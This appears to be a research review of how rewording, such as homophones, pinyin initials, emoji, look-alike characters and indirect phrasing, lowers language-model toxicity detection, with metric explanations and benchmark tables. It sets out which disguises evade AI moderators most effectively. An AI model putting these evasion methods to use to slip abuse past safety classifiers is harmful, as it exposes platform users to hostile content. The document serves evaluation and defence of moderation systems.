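# How language models lose toxicity detection when text is reworded: evidence across model families and languages

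## What does it mean for a moderation model to lose detection?

Toxicity detection means deciding whether a text is rude, hostile or demeaning enough to break the rules of the place where it appears. Social networks and comment sections rely on it because they receive far more posts than their staff can read, and chatbot makers use it to screen their products' inputs and outputs. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race, religion or disability. For example, insulting a stranger's intelligence can be toxic without being hate speech.

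Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, now do much of this work, and current ones handle plainly worded abuse well. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), an audit of four such models, each scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy on HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful texts that a model flags and the share of harmless texts that it lets through. Most models miss an insult more often when it is oddly spelled or only hinted at. The size of the increase depends on the model, the language and how researchers measure it.

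### Instruction, text and label

A moderator is any model or service that decides whether a text breaks a content rule. An operator can use a general-purpose language model as a moderator by giving it the rule and the text and asking for a label. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, gave nine models an instruction of this type. It told the model to answer 1, and to copy out the toxic part, if a sentence contained insults, discrimination, threats or incitement to hatred. The model was to answer 0 for ordinary negative comments and for sentences of unclear meaning. A model that cannot make out a respelled word is therefore following its instruction when it answers 0.

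Older detectors learned what to flag from thousands of labelled comments. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes the shift from this method to prompting language models, and says that different models often disagree markedly about the same text. *To Jev or Not?* (2026) says that law, platforms and researchers also define hate speech differently. It tests a simplified type of moderator that takes written criteria and can return only one of a fixed set of answers.

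With prompting, an operator can change the rule by editing a paragraph, but small edits can have large effects. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen-turbo the same sentences, disguised with look-alike characters, under two Chinese instructions. It flagged 85.9 percent of them under the main instruction and 46.9 percent under a shorter one without the definition of toxicity. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that adding detailed enforcement rules to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of real posts from the social network Bluesky that models flagged.

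A guard model is a language model that its developer has trained further specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. This training usually builds in a fixed list of harms, which can make the model hard to adapt to a different policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4 and to Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was derived from. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the guard model caught 50 percent of the unsafe ones and the general model caught 83 percent. Only about two dozen of the posts were unsafe, so these percentages are rough, but the general model also had the higher F1, a combined score explained below, on two sets with far more unsafe posts.

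Customers of commercial moderation services can't see the model. They send a text, receive confidence scores for categories such as insult or threat, and choose the score at which to act. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services with more than five million queries. One was Perspective API, long a standard tool in academic work on toxicity, which its owner, Jigsaw, will keep running only until December 31, 2026. Platforms also combine automated and human labeling. Bluesky's own service assigns six of its nine main labels automatically, and human staff assign the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

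### Surface disguise and implicit toxicity

Surface disguise changes a text's spelling, characters, order or symbols but leaves its meaning recoverable by a human reader. A mild case is writing "idiot" as "1diot". Implicit toxicity conveys hostility through hints, irony or stereotypes, without any openly abusive word. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild Chinese example that translates as "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." A list of banned terms would not catch this sentence, because each word is harmless on its own.

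Disguised and implicit insults are hard to moderate for different reasons. A model has to recover the word in a disguised insult, but judging it is then as easy as if it were spelled normally. When the insult is implicit, the model can read every word and still has to infer what the writer means. Hartmann and colleagues examined errors by all five commercial services and found that implicit hate was among the most common reasons for a miss, at 19 to 28 percent of the missed texts they coded. Spelling variations accounted for 3 percent at most. These shares depend on what the test sets contained, and neither of the two sets used was designed to collect disguised text.

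Writers can also combine the two. Kang and colleagues repeat the keyboard sentence with a picture symbol in place of the word "brain". A test built from such combinations gives a single score for two separate difficulties. Many implicit texts also have no plainly worded original. ToxiGen, a widely used collection of implicit hate speech, consists largely of sentences that a language model wrote from scratch. A moderation model may do badly on these sentences, but we can't measure a loss in detection without an original to compare them with.

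### The basic rates

Suppose a moderator receives 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless texts. It flags 920 of the toxic ones and 270 of the harmless ones.

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that the moderator flags, here 92 percent. The miss rate is the share it doesn't flag, 8 percent. Several papers call the miss rate the attack success rate, because each miss is a success for someone trying to get a toxic text through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the moderator flags, here 27 percent. If the moderator flags only 660 of the toxic texts after they are reworded, its detection rate falls to 66 percent. The detection loss is the difference between the two detection rates, 26 percentage points.

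F1 combines two quantities in one score between 0 and 1. One is the detection rate. The other is precision, the share of flagged texts that really are toxic, which here is 920 out of 1,190, or 77 percent. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

The result is 0.84. The harmonic mean is low when either quantity is low, so a moderator that flags almost nothing cannot get a high F1 on a balanced test.

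Unlike the other rates, F1 has the weakness that it depends on the proportion of texts that are toxic. In a stream where only 27 of every 1,000 texts are toxic, about the share that Majumdar and colleagues found in random Bluesky posts, the same moderator would still catch 92 percent of the toxic texts. But it would also flag about 263 harmless texts, so precision would drop to 9 percent and F1 to 0.16, even though the moderator had not changed.

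The Bluesky data show the same effect. Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts and 0.92 on a set in which 84 percent of the posts were unsafe. The two sets also contain different kinds of posts, so the share of unsafe posts cannot explain the whole gap. But Bluesky's own service scored 0.91 on the second set only because the researchers had drawn that set from posts the service had already flagged. A rule that marks every post as unsafe would do equally well. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives the same warning about a model that rates storm or earthquake damage to buildings. When most cases in a test are positive, a model that starts flagging more cases can gain in recall, accuracy and F1 while its ability to tell positive cases from negative ones stays the same or gets worse.

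### One injury, three different losses

A moderator's readiness to flag a text depends on its threshold, which is the strength of evidence it needs to call the text toxic. The idea comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. In the theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarizes it, an observer receives some amount of evidence on each occasion and reports a signal whenever that amount exceeds a threshold. A commercial service exposes its scores and lets the customer set the threshold. A language model that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but it behaves as if it had one, and researchers can estimate it from the model's errors.

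To see how much depends on that setting, suppose a moderator gives each text a toxicity score. Harmless texts average 0 and toxic texts average 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap somewhat. Rewording makes the toxic texts look milder and lowers their average score from 2 to 1, while the scores of harmless texts don't change.

With the threshold at 0.6, the average toxic text scores 1.4 standard deviations above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, 92 percent of toxic texts exceed the threshold. After rewording, the average is only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, and the share falls to 66 percent. By chance, 27 percent of harmless texts also score above 0.6. The same calculation for a lax and a strict threshold gives the following figures.

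| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate, original texts | Detection rate, reworded texts | Detection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 (lax) | 69% | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| 0.6 | 27% | 92% | 66% | 26 points |
| 2 (strict) | 2% | 50% | 16% | 34 points |

In all three rows, the rewording lowered the average toxic score by the same amount, one standard deviation. But a reader who saw only the last column would conclude that the lax moderator was robust and the strict one fragile.

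Which threshold shows the larger loss can depend on the unit. At the lax threshold the miss rate rises from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, about elevenfold. At the strict one it rises from 50 to 84 percent, which is less than double but a larger increase in points. In this example the loss in detection peaks at 38 points, at a threshold of 1.5, and shrinks as the threshold rises further. At a threshold of 4 the detection rate starts at only about 2 percent, so falling to nearly zero is a loss of only 2 points.

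### Separability, or d'

A measure that reports the same damage in all three rows has to take false positives into account. Separability, written d' and pronounced "dee-prime", is how far apart a moderator places toxic and harmless texts, whatever its threshold. The formula needs only two rates:

d' = z(detection rate) - z(false positive rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 percent lies below 1, so z(84%) is roughly 1, and z(16%) is roughly -1 by symmetry. In the middle row of the table, z(92%) is 1.4 and z(27%) is -0.6, so d' is 2.0 on the original texts. After rewording, z(66%) is 0.4 and d' is 1.0. Apart from rounding, the other two rows also give a d' of 2 before rewording and 1 after. A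 d' of zero would mean that the moderator flags toxic and harmless texts equally often.

The correction can reverse a ranking based on miss rates alone, as figures from two real services show. On the implicit hate speech of ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues report that Google's moderation service missed 35.5 percent of the toxic texts and flagged 39.1 percent of the harmless ones, while Perspective API missed 75.4 percent and flagged 1.2 percent. Putting these rates into the formula gives a d' of about 0.65 for Google's service and 1.57 for Perspective. Perspective was therefore much better at telling toxic texts from harmless ones, and it missed more toxic texts because its cut-off was very strict. The audit also reports the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible cut-offs and equals the chance that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one. Perspective does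 better on this measure too, by 82.9 to 65.0 percent.

On the random Bluesky posts, by contrast, the Llama guard model caught fewer unsafe posts than the general Llama model and flagged slightly more harmless ones. Changing the threshold moves both rates in the same direction, so it could not close that gap. The figures imply a d' of roughly 1.5 for the guard model and 2.6 for the general one.

The standard formula for estimating the threshold is c = -½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false positive rate)], where a lower value means the model flags more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used it in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They varied the instructions given to 13 models and counted each refusal as a flag. All 13 models refused more readily when the instruction stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Effects on d' were smaller, and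 their direction varied by model. Refusing a request is a different task from labelling a post, but the result makes it likely that much of the sensitivity to instructions in moderation also comes from a shift in the threshold. We can't tell whether such a shift explains Qwen-turbo's 39-point drop, because Yang and colleagues reported detection rates but not false positive rates for the shorter instruction.

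Rewording a text can change c even when the moderator's threshold stays the same. This is because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the toxic and harmless averages, and rewording moves that midpoint. In the example with the threshold at 0.6, c rises from -0.4 to 0.1, which could be misread as the moderator becoming more reluctant to flag text.

The simple formula for d' also assumes that the scores of toxic and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose instead that toxic scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, with the averages still at 2 and 0. The formula then gives the same moderator a d' of 1.3 at a threshold of 0 and 2.0 at a threshold of 2. Rewording could well produce this wider spread, since a disguise may hide the decisive word completely in one text and barely change it in another. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues for fitting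 models that allow unequal widths, which requires results at several thresholds. Most moderation studies publish one detection rate and at most one false positive rate, so readers can often compute only the equal-width version. That version is a rough guide and is most reliable for large differences.

A smaller problem is that z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a common fix, the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count of flags and one case to each total.

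### What a sound test needs

The same version of the moderator should judge each text before and after rewording, under the same instruction. If the reworded texts come from a different collection, a difference in subject or length can be mistaken for an effect of rewording. Pairing also shows which verdicts changed. A net loss of 260 detections in 1,000 texts might consist of 280 texts that the moderator no longer flags and 20 that it newly flags. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, excludes the texts whose verdict stayed the same and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) used it in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* to test the effect of changing the models' task while keeping the inputs the same.

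Human readers should confirm that the hostile meaning survived. Otherwise the test counts correct decisions as misses. Take the moderator with the threshold at 0.6 and suppose that rewording did not impair it at all, but turned one toxic text in five into a harmless one. It now flags 92 percent of the four-fifths that are still toxic and 27 percent of the rest:

0.92 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.79

A researcher who believed all the texts were toxic would report a 79 percent detection rate and a 13-point loss, when the true loss is zero.

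Yang and colleagues had four annotators rate how understandable each disguised sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped sentences that scored below 3. The average rating was 3.9, but it ranged from 3.5 to 4.5 across eight kinds of disguise, so people also found some kinds harder to understand than others. These ratings only partly check whether the meaning was preserved, since a reader may understand a sentence but no longer find it offensive. Kang and colleagues addressed this by counting only texts that an independent judge had found toxic, and verifying them by hand.

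Harmless texts need the same treatment as toxic ones, but studies skip this step more often than the others. Two variations on the worked example, both with a threshold of 0.6, show what can go wrong.

In one case, the moderator scores text as more toxic just because the spelling is odd. Toxic texts keep their average score of 2, while harmless texts rise from 0 to 1 when reworded. The detection rate stays at 92 percent, so the detection loss is zero, but the false positive rate rises from 27 to 66 percent and d' halves. Researchers who didn't test reworded harmless texts would conclude that rewording had not harmed this moderator.

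In the other, rewording lowers every score by one, for toxic and harmless text alike. Detection falls from 92 to 66 percent, the same 26-point loss as before. False positives also fall, from 27 to 5 percent, and d' remains at 2, so the moderator still separates the two groups as well as it did before rewording. Lowering its threshold by one would restore both original rates.

Gugg and colleagues found something like this second pattern when they had a language model reword test prompts in the vocabulary of finance, sports, social media and chemical engineering. On one of their benchmarks, toxic verdicts became rarer for both the toxic and the harmless prompts. Those verdicts were on models' replies to the prompts, so the study does not measure detection loss in the prompts themselves. The researchers also used another language model to check whether the meaning had survived, but only for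 harmful inputs, because they considered errors in the harmless ones less important for safety. Those errors matter just as much for estimating separability. Yang and colleagues did measure false positives, but on harmless sentences that appear to have kept their ordinary spelling. Such a check can reveal overcorrection, where a moderator detects more toxic text but also flags many harmless texts. It cannot show how a moderator treats harmless writing full of symbols or abbreviations, as much casual writing online is.

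Researchers also have to count the same way on both sides of a comparison. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined success rates in studies that try to make chatbots comply with harmful requests. One study reported 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The higher figure counted a request as successful if the best of 392 responses was, while the lower one used one response per request. An outcome with a 1 percent chance per attempt will occur at least once in 392 attempts 98 percent of the time. The equivalent in moderation is to count a text as missed if any of its reworded versions gets through. Kang and colleagues instead count each version separately, which gives a lower miss rate.

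A judge's errors can also distort a comparison between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail on half of the requests, and an automatic judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the expected measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent.

A paper that reports only the miss rate on disguised text can't show how many of the misses the disguise caused. Suppose a moderator misses 34 percent of a set of disguised insults. Without its miss rate on the original wording, called the clean baseline, we can't tell whether the disguise caused most of those misses or none. The baseline can be high. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, between 31 and 52 percent of the supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any alteration, partly because many of them,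 such as a question about using adult dating apps, broke no rule.

A baseline on the original texts can show that a moderator misses more toxic texts after rewording, provided the rewording preserved their meaning. Without false positive rates, however, we can't tell whether the moderator has become worse at distinguishing toxic from harmless text or scores all reworded text lower and needs only a new threshold. Kang and colleagues calculate attack success rate by dividing the number of toxic texts judged safe by the total number of toxic texts, so harmless texts don't affect the result. A moderator that flagged every message would therefore have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score.

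## How much did different model families lose on the same disguised Chinese text?

Writers can disguise Chinese words in many ways because many characters share a pronunciation, most consist of smaller components, and some have both a simplified and a traditional form. *ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) links the practice to censorship by word list, which led Chinese internet users to replace sensitive words with emoji or homophones (characters or words that sound the same but are written differently).

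Two benchmarks, ToxiCloakCN from 2024 and CNTP from 2025, tested several models on the same disguised Chinese sentences. Both draw on ToxiCN, a labelled collection of posts from Chinese sites such as Zhihu and Tieba. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the losses describe the models of 2024 and early 2025. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models such as GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus.

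### ToxiCloakCN

Xiao and colleagues took 2,293 offensive sentences that contained a word from a list of swearwords. They added 2,289 harmless ones, preferring those that also contained a listed swearword, so a moderator could not do well just by spotting swearwords. They made one version of the set with homophones and another with emoji, changing about 30 percent of the characters each time. They disguised the harmless sentences as well as the offensive ones, which CNTP does not do.

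The measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding offensive sentences and for finding harmless ones. With equal numbers of both, a moderator that flags nothing still gets about 0.33, because its F1 is about 0.67 for harmless sentences and 0 for offensive ones.

With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o lost more macro F1 to homophones than three smaller open-weight models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families, but it still scored highest. Its score fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with homophones, a loss of 0.069, and to 0.754 with emoji. The smaller models started at 0.69 to 0.70. They fell to about 0.67 with homophones, a loss of 0.022 to 0.031, and to between 0.64 and 0.65 with emoji. Xiao and colleagues had trained the smaller models further on another Chinese collection of offensive text, but used GPT-4o as it was.

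A model can also lose little on disguised text because it already did badly on the undisguised version. Xiao and colleagues broke the errors down by topic and found that all the models made more mistakes on disguised text, whether it was about race, gender, sexuality or region. For the three open-weight models, the increase was smallest on insults against people from particular regions. The researchers suggest that the extra training data contained little of this material, so the models did badly on it with or without a disguise.

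The study also includes a simple filter that flags any sentence containing a listed swearword. Its published score drops from 0.300 to 0.003 when homophones disguise the text. A steep drop makes sense, since homophones remove the exact strings the filter searches for. But a filter that had merely stopped flagging sentences would have a macro F1 of about 0.33, so 0.003 must be a different metric or an error.

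### How CNTP disguises an insult

Yang and colleagues built the CNTP benchmark from 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences. They had GPT-4o-mini mark the toxic part of each toxic sentence, and human annotators judged 98.6 percent of these markings correct. The researchers then disguised only the marked words, in eight ways that fall into three groups.

Three of the disguises change how the text looks. One substitutes look-alike characters, another splits a character into its components, and the third switches from the simplified characters normally used in mainland China to the traditional ones normally used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau.

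Another three are based on sound. They use homophones, pinyin (the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters), or only the first letter of each pinyin syllable. These initials are often ambiguous. Yang and colleagues point out that "SR" fits both the Chinese word for a birthday and the phrase for killing someone.

The last two work through meaning. They shuffle the order of the characters or replace some of them with emoji.

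Eight versions of 2,533 sentences would make 20,264 texts, and 20,087 remained after the readability check. The average rating of 3.94 out of 5 therefore describes nearly all of the texts. Each disguise changed between 27 and 29 percent of the characters on average, so the amount of altered text can't explain why some disguises caused much larger losses than others.

Software generated these disguises by applying rules. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, object that such tests ignore the creativity of real users, so they collected 500 disguised posts from the social network RedNote instead. CNTP is less realistic, but it includes the original wording of every disguised insult, which the RedNote posts lack.

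### Losses by model

Of the nine models, three are from OpenAI and six are from Chinese developers. R1-Llama-8B, one of the six, is a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The table gives detection rates in percent under Chinese instructions. The averages cover all eight disguises. The last column leaves out traditional characters and full pinyin, the only two disguises that raised some models' detection rates.

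| Model | Developer | Original texts | Disguised texts | Loss (points) | Loss over six disguises (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | Alibaba | 90.6 | 85.6 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 81.3 | 72.6 | 8.7 | 14.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | 90.6 | 78.9 | 11.7 | 14.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | DeepSeek | 72.5 | 60.0 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| GLM-4-Air | Zhipu AI | 89.5 | 73.7 | 15.8 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 85.5 | 67.0 | 18.6 | 24.6 |
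| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 90.9 | 70.3 | 20.7 | 23.5 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 91.8 | 70.1 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 83.1 | 59.5 | 23.5 | 29.8 |

(Losses are calculated before rounding.)

The average detection rate fell for all nine models, by between 5 and 23.5 points. o3-mini, which was best at detecting ordinary insults, had the second-largest loss. R1-Llama-8B had a moderate loss only because it started from the lowest detection rate, and on disguised text it did about as badly as DeepSeek-V3.

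A model's family is a poor predictor of its loss in these results. The two Qwen models' losses differ by 15.7 points, almost as much as the best and worst of all nine models. OpenAI's models lost between 8.7 and 21.7 points. Country of origin made little difference either. The three American models lost an average of 16.3 points and the six Chinese models 14.9, and Yang and colleagues also conclude that the Chinese models had no clear advantage. Larger models didn't always lose less than smaller ones. Yi-1.5-9B lost half as much as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

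Qwen-turbo's lead depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. Its large drop under the shorter one was not limited to look-alike characters. Yang and colleagues also tried a longer instruction and two other models, and averaging over the eight disguises gives these detection rates:

| Model | Main instruction | Shorter | Longer, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 85.6% | 45.3% | 61.7% |
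| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% | 69.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 57.4% | 40.5% |

Under the shorter instruction, Qwen-turbo falls from first place to last, while Qwen2.5-7B barely changes. The study doesn't give rates on the original sentences for the two alternative instructions, so we can't calculate the losses under them. It also doesn't report Qwen-turbo's false positive rate, so the main instruction may have made the model flag more text of every kind, toxic or not. GPT-4o's loss rises from 8.7 to 33 points when the same instruction is in English.

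### Losses by disguise

The next table shows the nine models' average detection rate for each disguise. Their average on the original sentences was 86.2 percent. Readability is the annotators' average rating out of 5.

| Disguise | Group | Readability | Average detection rate | Change (points) | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophones | Sound | 4.2 | 51.3% | -34.8 | 39.0 to 68.1% |
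| Pinyin initials | Sound | 3.5 | 56.5% | -29.6 | 41.7 to 79.1% |
| Look-alike characters | Look | 3.7 | 69.3% | -16.9 | 59.6 to 85.9% |
| Split characters | Look | 3.5 | 69.4% | -16.8 | 56.0 to 83.0% |
| Emoji | Meaning | 3.9 | 73.6% | -12.6 | 58.4 to 90.2% |
| Shuffled order | Meaning | 3.8 | 77.5% | -8.7 | 63.8 to 89.9% |
| Full pinyin | Sound | 4.4 | 79.4% | -6.8 | 60.0 to 94.0% |
| Traditional characters | Look | 4.5 | 89.7% | +3.5 | 81.3 to 94.9% |

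Homophones lowered detection rates the most for eight of the nine models. o3-mini's rate fell from 91.8 to 48.6 percent and DeepSeek-V3's from 83.1 to 39.0 percent. Even Qwen-turbo lost 22.5 points. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, whose rate fell very slightly more with initials.

Yang and colleagues write that detection rates on homophones and initials were consistently below 60 percent, but two of the nine models were exceptions. Under Chinese instructions, Qwen-turbo caught 68.1 percent of the homophones and 79.1 percent of the initials, and Yi-1.5-9B caught 60.7 and 69.2 percent.

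The annotators, by contrast, found homophones easy to understand. They rated them 4.2 out of 5, the third-highest score among the eight disguises, so unreadable text doesn't explain why the models missed them. It may explain some of the misses on initials and split characters, which the annotators found hardest to understand.

Full pinyin and homophones give the models roughly the same information about sound, but the models' detection rate was 28 points higher for full pinyin. This may be because a homophone has a meaning of its own, which can lead the model to a wrong but possible reading, whereas Latin letters in the middle of a Chinese sentence obviously stand for something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the replacement for the word "traitor" reads literally as "Korean rocket", and GPT-4o found nothing toxic in the sentence. Reducing the pinyin to initials removes most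 of the sound, and the average detection rate drops by another 23 points.

Some losses depended on the combination of model and disguise. DeepSeek-V3 lost 23.6 points on text disguised with emoji, and o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B each lost more than 20, but Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B lost about one point or less.

### When a disguise raises detection

Seven of the nine models flagged more insults in traditional characters than in the original spelling. With about 2,500 texts per disguise, a difference of one point could easily be chance, so the tiny gains of o3-mini and Yi-1.5-9B may not be real. Three models gained far more than that: GPT-4o rose by 12.4 points to 93.7 percent, and R1-Llama-8B and GPT-4o-mini each rose by almost 9. Qwen-turbo and GLM-4-Air gained about 4 points. Full pinyin also raised the rates of two models, GPT-4o by 7.3 points and Qwen-turbo by 3.3.

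The readability check can't have produced GPT-4o's gain. Even if all 177 texts it removed had been traditional-character versions of sentences that GPT-4o missed, removing them would have raised GPT-4o's rate only from 81.3 to 87.4 percent.

Models learn traditional characters from ordinary text, which explains why this disguise hides so little. Where detection improves, Yang and colleagues suggest that such changes make models more sensitive to harmful content. The insult also stands out because only the toxic words switch script, and a model might flag the sentence more readily because of that switch. If so, it might also flag harmless sentences with a few traditional characters, but CNTP contains no disguised harmless sentences to test this.

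These gains make GPT-4o's average loss look small. Six disguises lowered its detection rate by a total of 89.6 points, and two raised it by a total of 19.7, for a net loss of 69.9 points, or 8.7 per disguise. If we count the gains as zero, the average loss is 11.2 points. If we leave out those two disguises, it is 14.9, and Yi-1.5-9B moves ahead of GPT-4o into second place. With homophones alone, GPT-4o lost 32.3 points.

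GPT-4o's detection rate on the original sentences may also be a poor baseline. It missed nearly one in five insults in their normal spelling but flagged many of the same insults in traditional characters, so it evidently could recognize them. Measured from its rate on traditional characters, its loss to homophones would be 44.7 points, close to DeepSeek-V3's 43.4 points on the same comparison.

The average over the eight disguises also weights them equally, though real users probably don't use them equally often. It would badly understate all nine models' losses on a site where people mainly use homophones, and overstate them on a site where traditional characters are common because many users come from Taiwan or Hong Kong.

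### Why the published F1 scores don't help

Yang and colleagues also report an F1 score for each model, between 0.55 and 0.65 under Chinese instructions. These scores could have shown whether Qwen-turbo just flagged text too readily, but they are inconsistent with the study's other figures.

For two models the researchers report the share of harmless sentences that each flagged, as a baseline for experiments with worked examples in the instruction. It was 2.24 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.71 percent for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3 therefore flagged about 60 of the 2,696 harmless sentences. It also caught 83.05 percent of the 2,533 original toxic sentences, or about 2,104. Its precision and F1 should be:

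precision = 2,104 ÷ (2,104 + 60) = 0.97

F1 = 2 × 0.97 × 0.83 ÷ (0.97 + 0.83) = 0.90

The published F1 is 0.59. For GPT-4o-mini, the same calculation gives 0.91, and the published score is 0.60. Both models would have had to flag more than 90 percent of the harmless original sentences to score that low.

Other ways of calculating F1 don't reproduce the published scores either. Using the average detection rates on disguised text gives 0.74 and 0.79. A macro F1 over all the disguised and harmless texts together comes closest, at 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini.

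The published F1 scores also follow the detection rates on original text almost exactly. The four models that caught more than 90 percent of the original insults score 0.64 or 0.65. For the other models, the score falls as the detection rate falls, down to 0.55 for R1-Llama-8B. The F1 scores seem to contain almost no information about disguised text or false positives. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-turbo and Yi-1.5-9B as relatively strong on F1, but o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B score the same as Yi-1.5-9B and slightly higher than Qwen-turbo.

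The two reported false positive rates are more useful because they allow an estimate of separability, or d', which is about 3.0 for both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on ordinary spelling. If disguising the text did not change the false positive rates, d' would fall to about 2.2 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.4 for GPT-4o-mini. That assumption probably understates the loss. When Wang and colleagues disguised texts that were harmless or too unclear to judge, the newer models they tested flagged 4.7 percentage points more of them on average. The same increase in false positives would lower DeepSeek-V3's d' to 1.7.

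### Why the two benchmarks report such different losses

Homophones lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.069 on ToxiCloakCN and by 32.3 percentage points on CNTP. Emoji lowered it by 0.042 and 8.0 points, respectively. The two benchmarks use the same source collection and change a similar share of the characters, so neither factor can explain much of the difference between their results.

Part of it comes from the measure. Macro F1 also counts the harmless sentences a moderator correctly leaves alone, so it falls more slowly than the detection rate. A moderator that flags 80 percent of offensive sentences and 20 percent of harmless ones has a macro F1 of 0.80 on a balanced set, about where GPT-4o started. If the false positive rate stays the same, the detection rate has to drop by about 14 points to bring macro F1 down to 0.727, GPT-4o's score with homophones, and by about 9 points to bring it down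 to 0.754, GPT-4o's score with emoji.

The measure can explain the whole difference for emoji, since 9 points is close to the 8.0 that GPT-4o lost on CNTP. It explains less than half of the difference for homophones, because 14 points is still far from 32.3.

A drop in false positives could hide more of the loss in detection. If homophones also cut the false positive rate in this example from 20 to 10 percent, a macro F1 of 0.727 would mean a 23-point drop in detection. ToxiCloakCN disguised its harmless sentences too, so their false positive rate could have fallen, but Xiao and colleagues report only the combined score.

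Which words are disguised probably matters as well. Xiao and colleagues replaced whichever words appeared in a general dictionary of homophones, so the insult itself could keep its normal spelling, whereas Yang and colleagues always disguised the toxic words. Xiao and colleagues call one emoji sentence that GPT-4o judged correctly a relatively simple case because its offensive keywords had not changed.

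Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters which words are disguised, using twelve newer models and disguises based on how characters look. In different versions of the same text, they disguised only the words that decide the label, only the surrounding text, or both. The models kept 77.3 percent of their correct verdicts when only the deciding words were disguised, 81.6 percent when only the surrounding text was, and 68.3 percent when both were. Overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points when only the deciding words were disguised and by 2.1 points when only the surrounding text was. Adjusting for the number of altered characters barely changed that gap.

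This supports the explanation, but the effect is much too small to account for the remaining 18 points by itself. It might be larger for homophones, because they can leave no visible trace of the insult, whereas a split character still shows its parts.

The two studies also used different instructions. Xiao and colleagues asked the models only whether a sentence was offensive. Yang and colleagues added the rule that sentences of unclear meaning count as non-toxic, so a toxic sentence can be labeled non-toxic when the model doesn't recognize its homophones. Neither study tried both instructions on the same disguised sentences, so we don't know how much of GPT-4o's larger loss on CNTP comes from that rule.

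## Do the frontier models of 2026 still miss disguised toxicity?

The frontier models of 2026 still miss disguised toxicity. In May, Kang and colleagues (2026) reported that seven moderators, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 69.5 percent of a set of disguised Chinese insults to be safe. In August, *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui et al., 2026) reported that seven frontier models let through 80.3 percent of real rule-breaking posts after repeated rewording. The nine older models tested on CNTP had missed an average of 29 percent of its disguised sentences.

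This doesn't mean moderation has become worse. Both new tests use harder texts, and Kang and colleagues' moderators already missed 68.4 percent of the insults before the researchers disguised them.

### Indirect wording did most of the damage

To build their test, CITA, Kang and colleagues had a language model write hostile replies to 1,361 discussion topics, then trained it to write more indirect ones. They then disguised the indirect replies with homophones, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji.

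In one of the milder examples, the first reply calls someone a quarrelsome nitpicker. In the indirect version, the person is only showing everyone "what ineffective speech looks like". The homophone version replaces "speech" with a word that ends in the character for salt.

The moderators were two commercial services, from Tencent and Baidu, and five language models. The table shows the share of toxic replies that each one classified as safe.

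| Moderator | Hostile replies | Indirect replies | Indirect and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 84.1% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| Baidu | 83.7% | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.2% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
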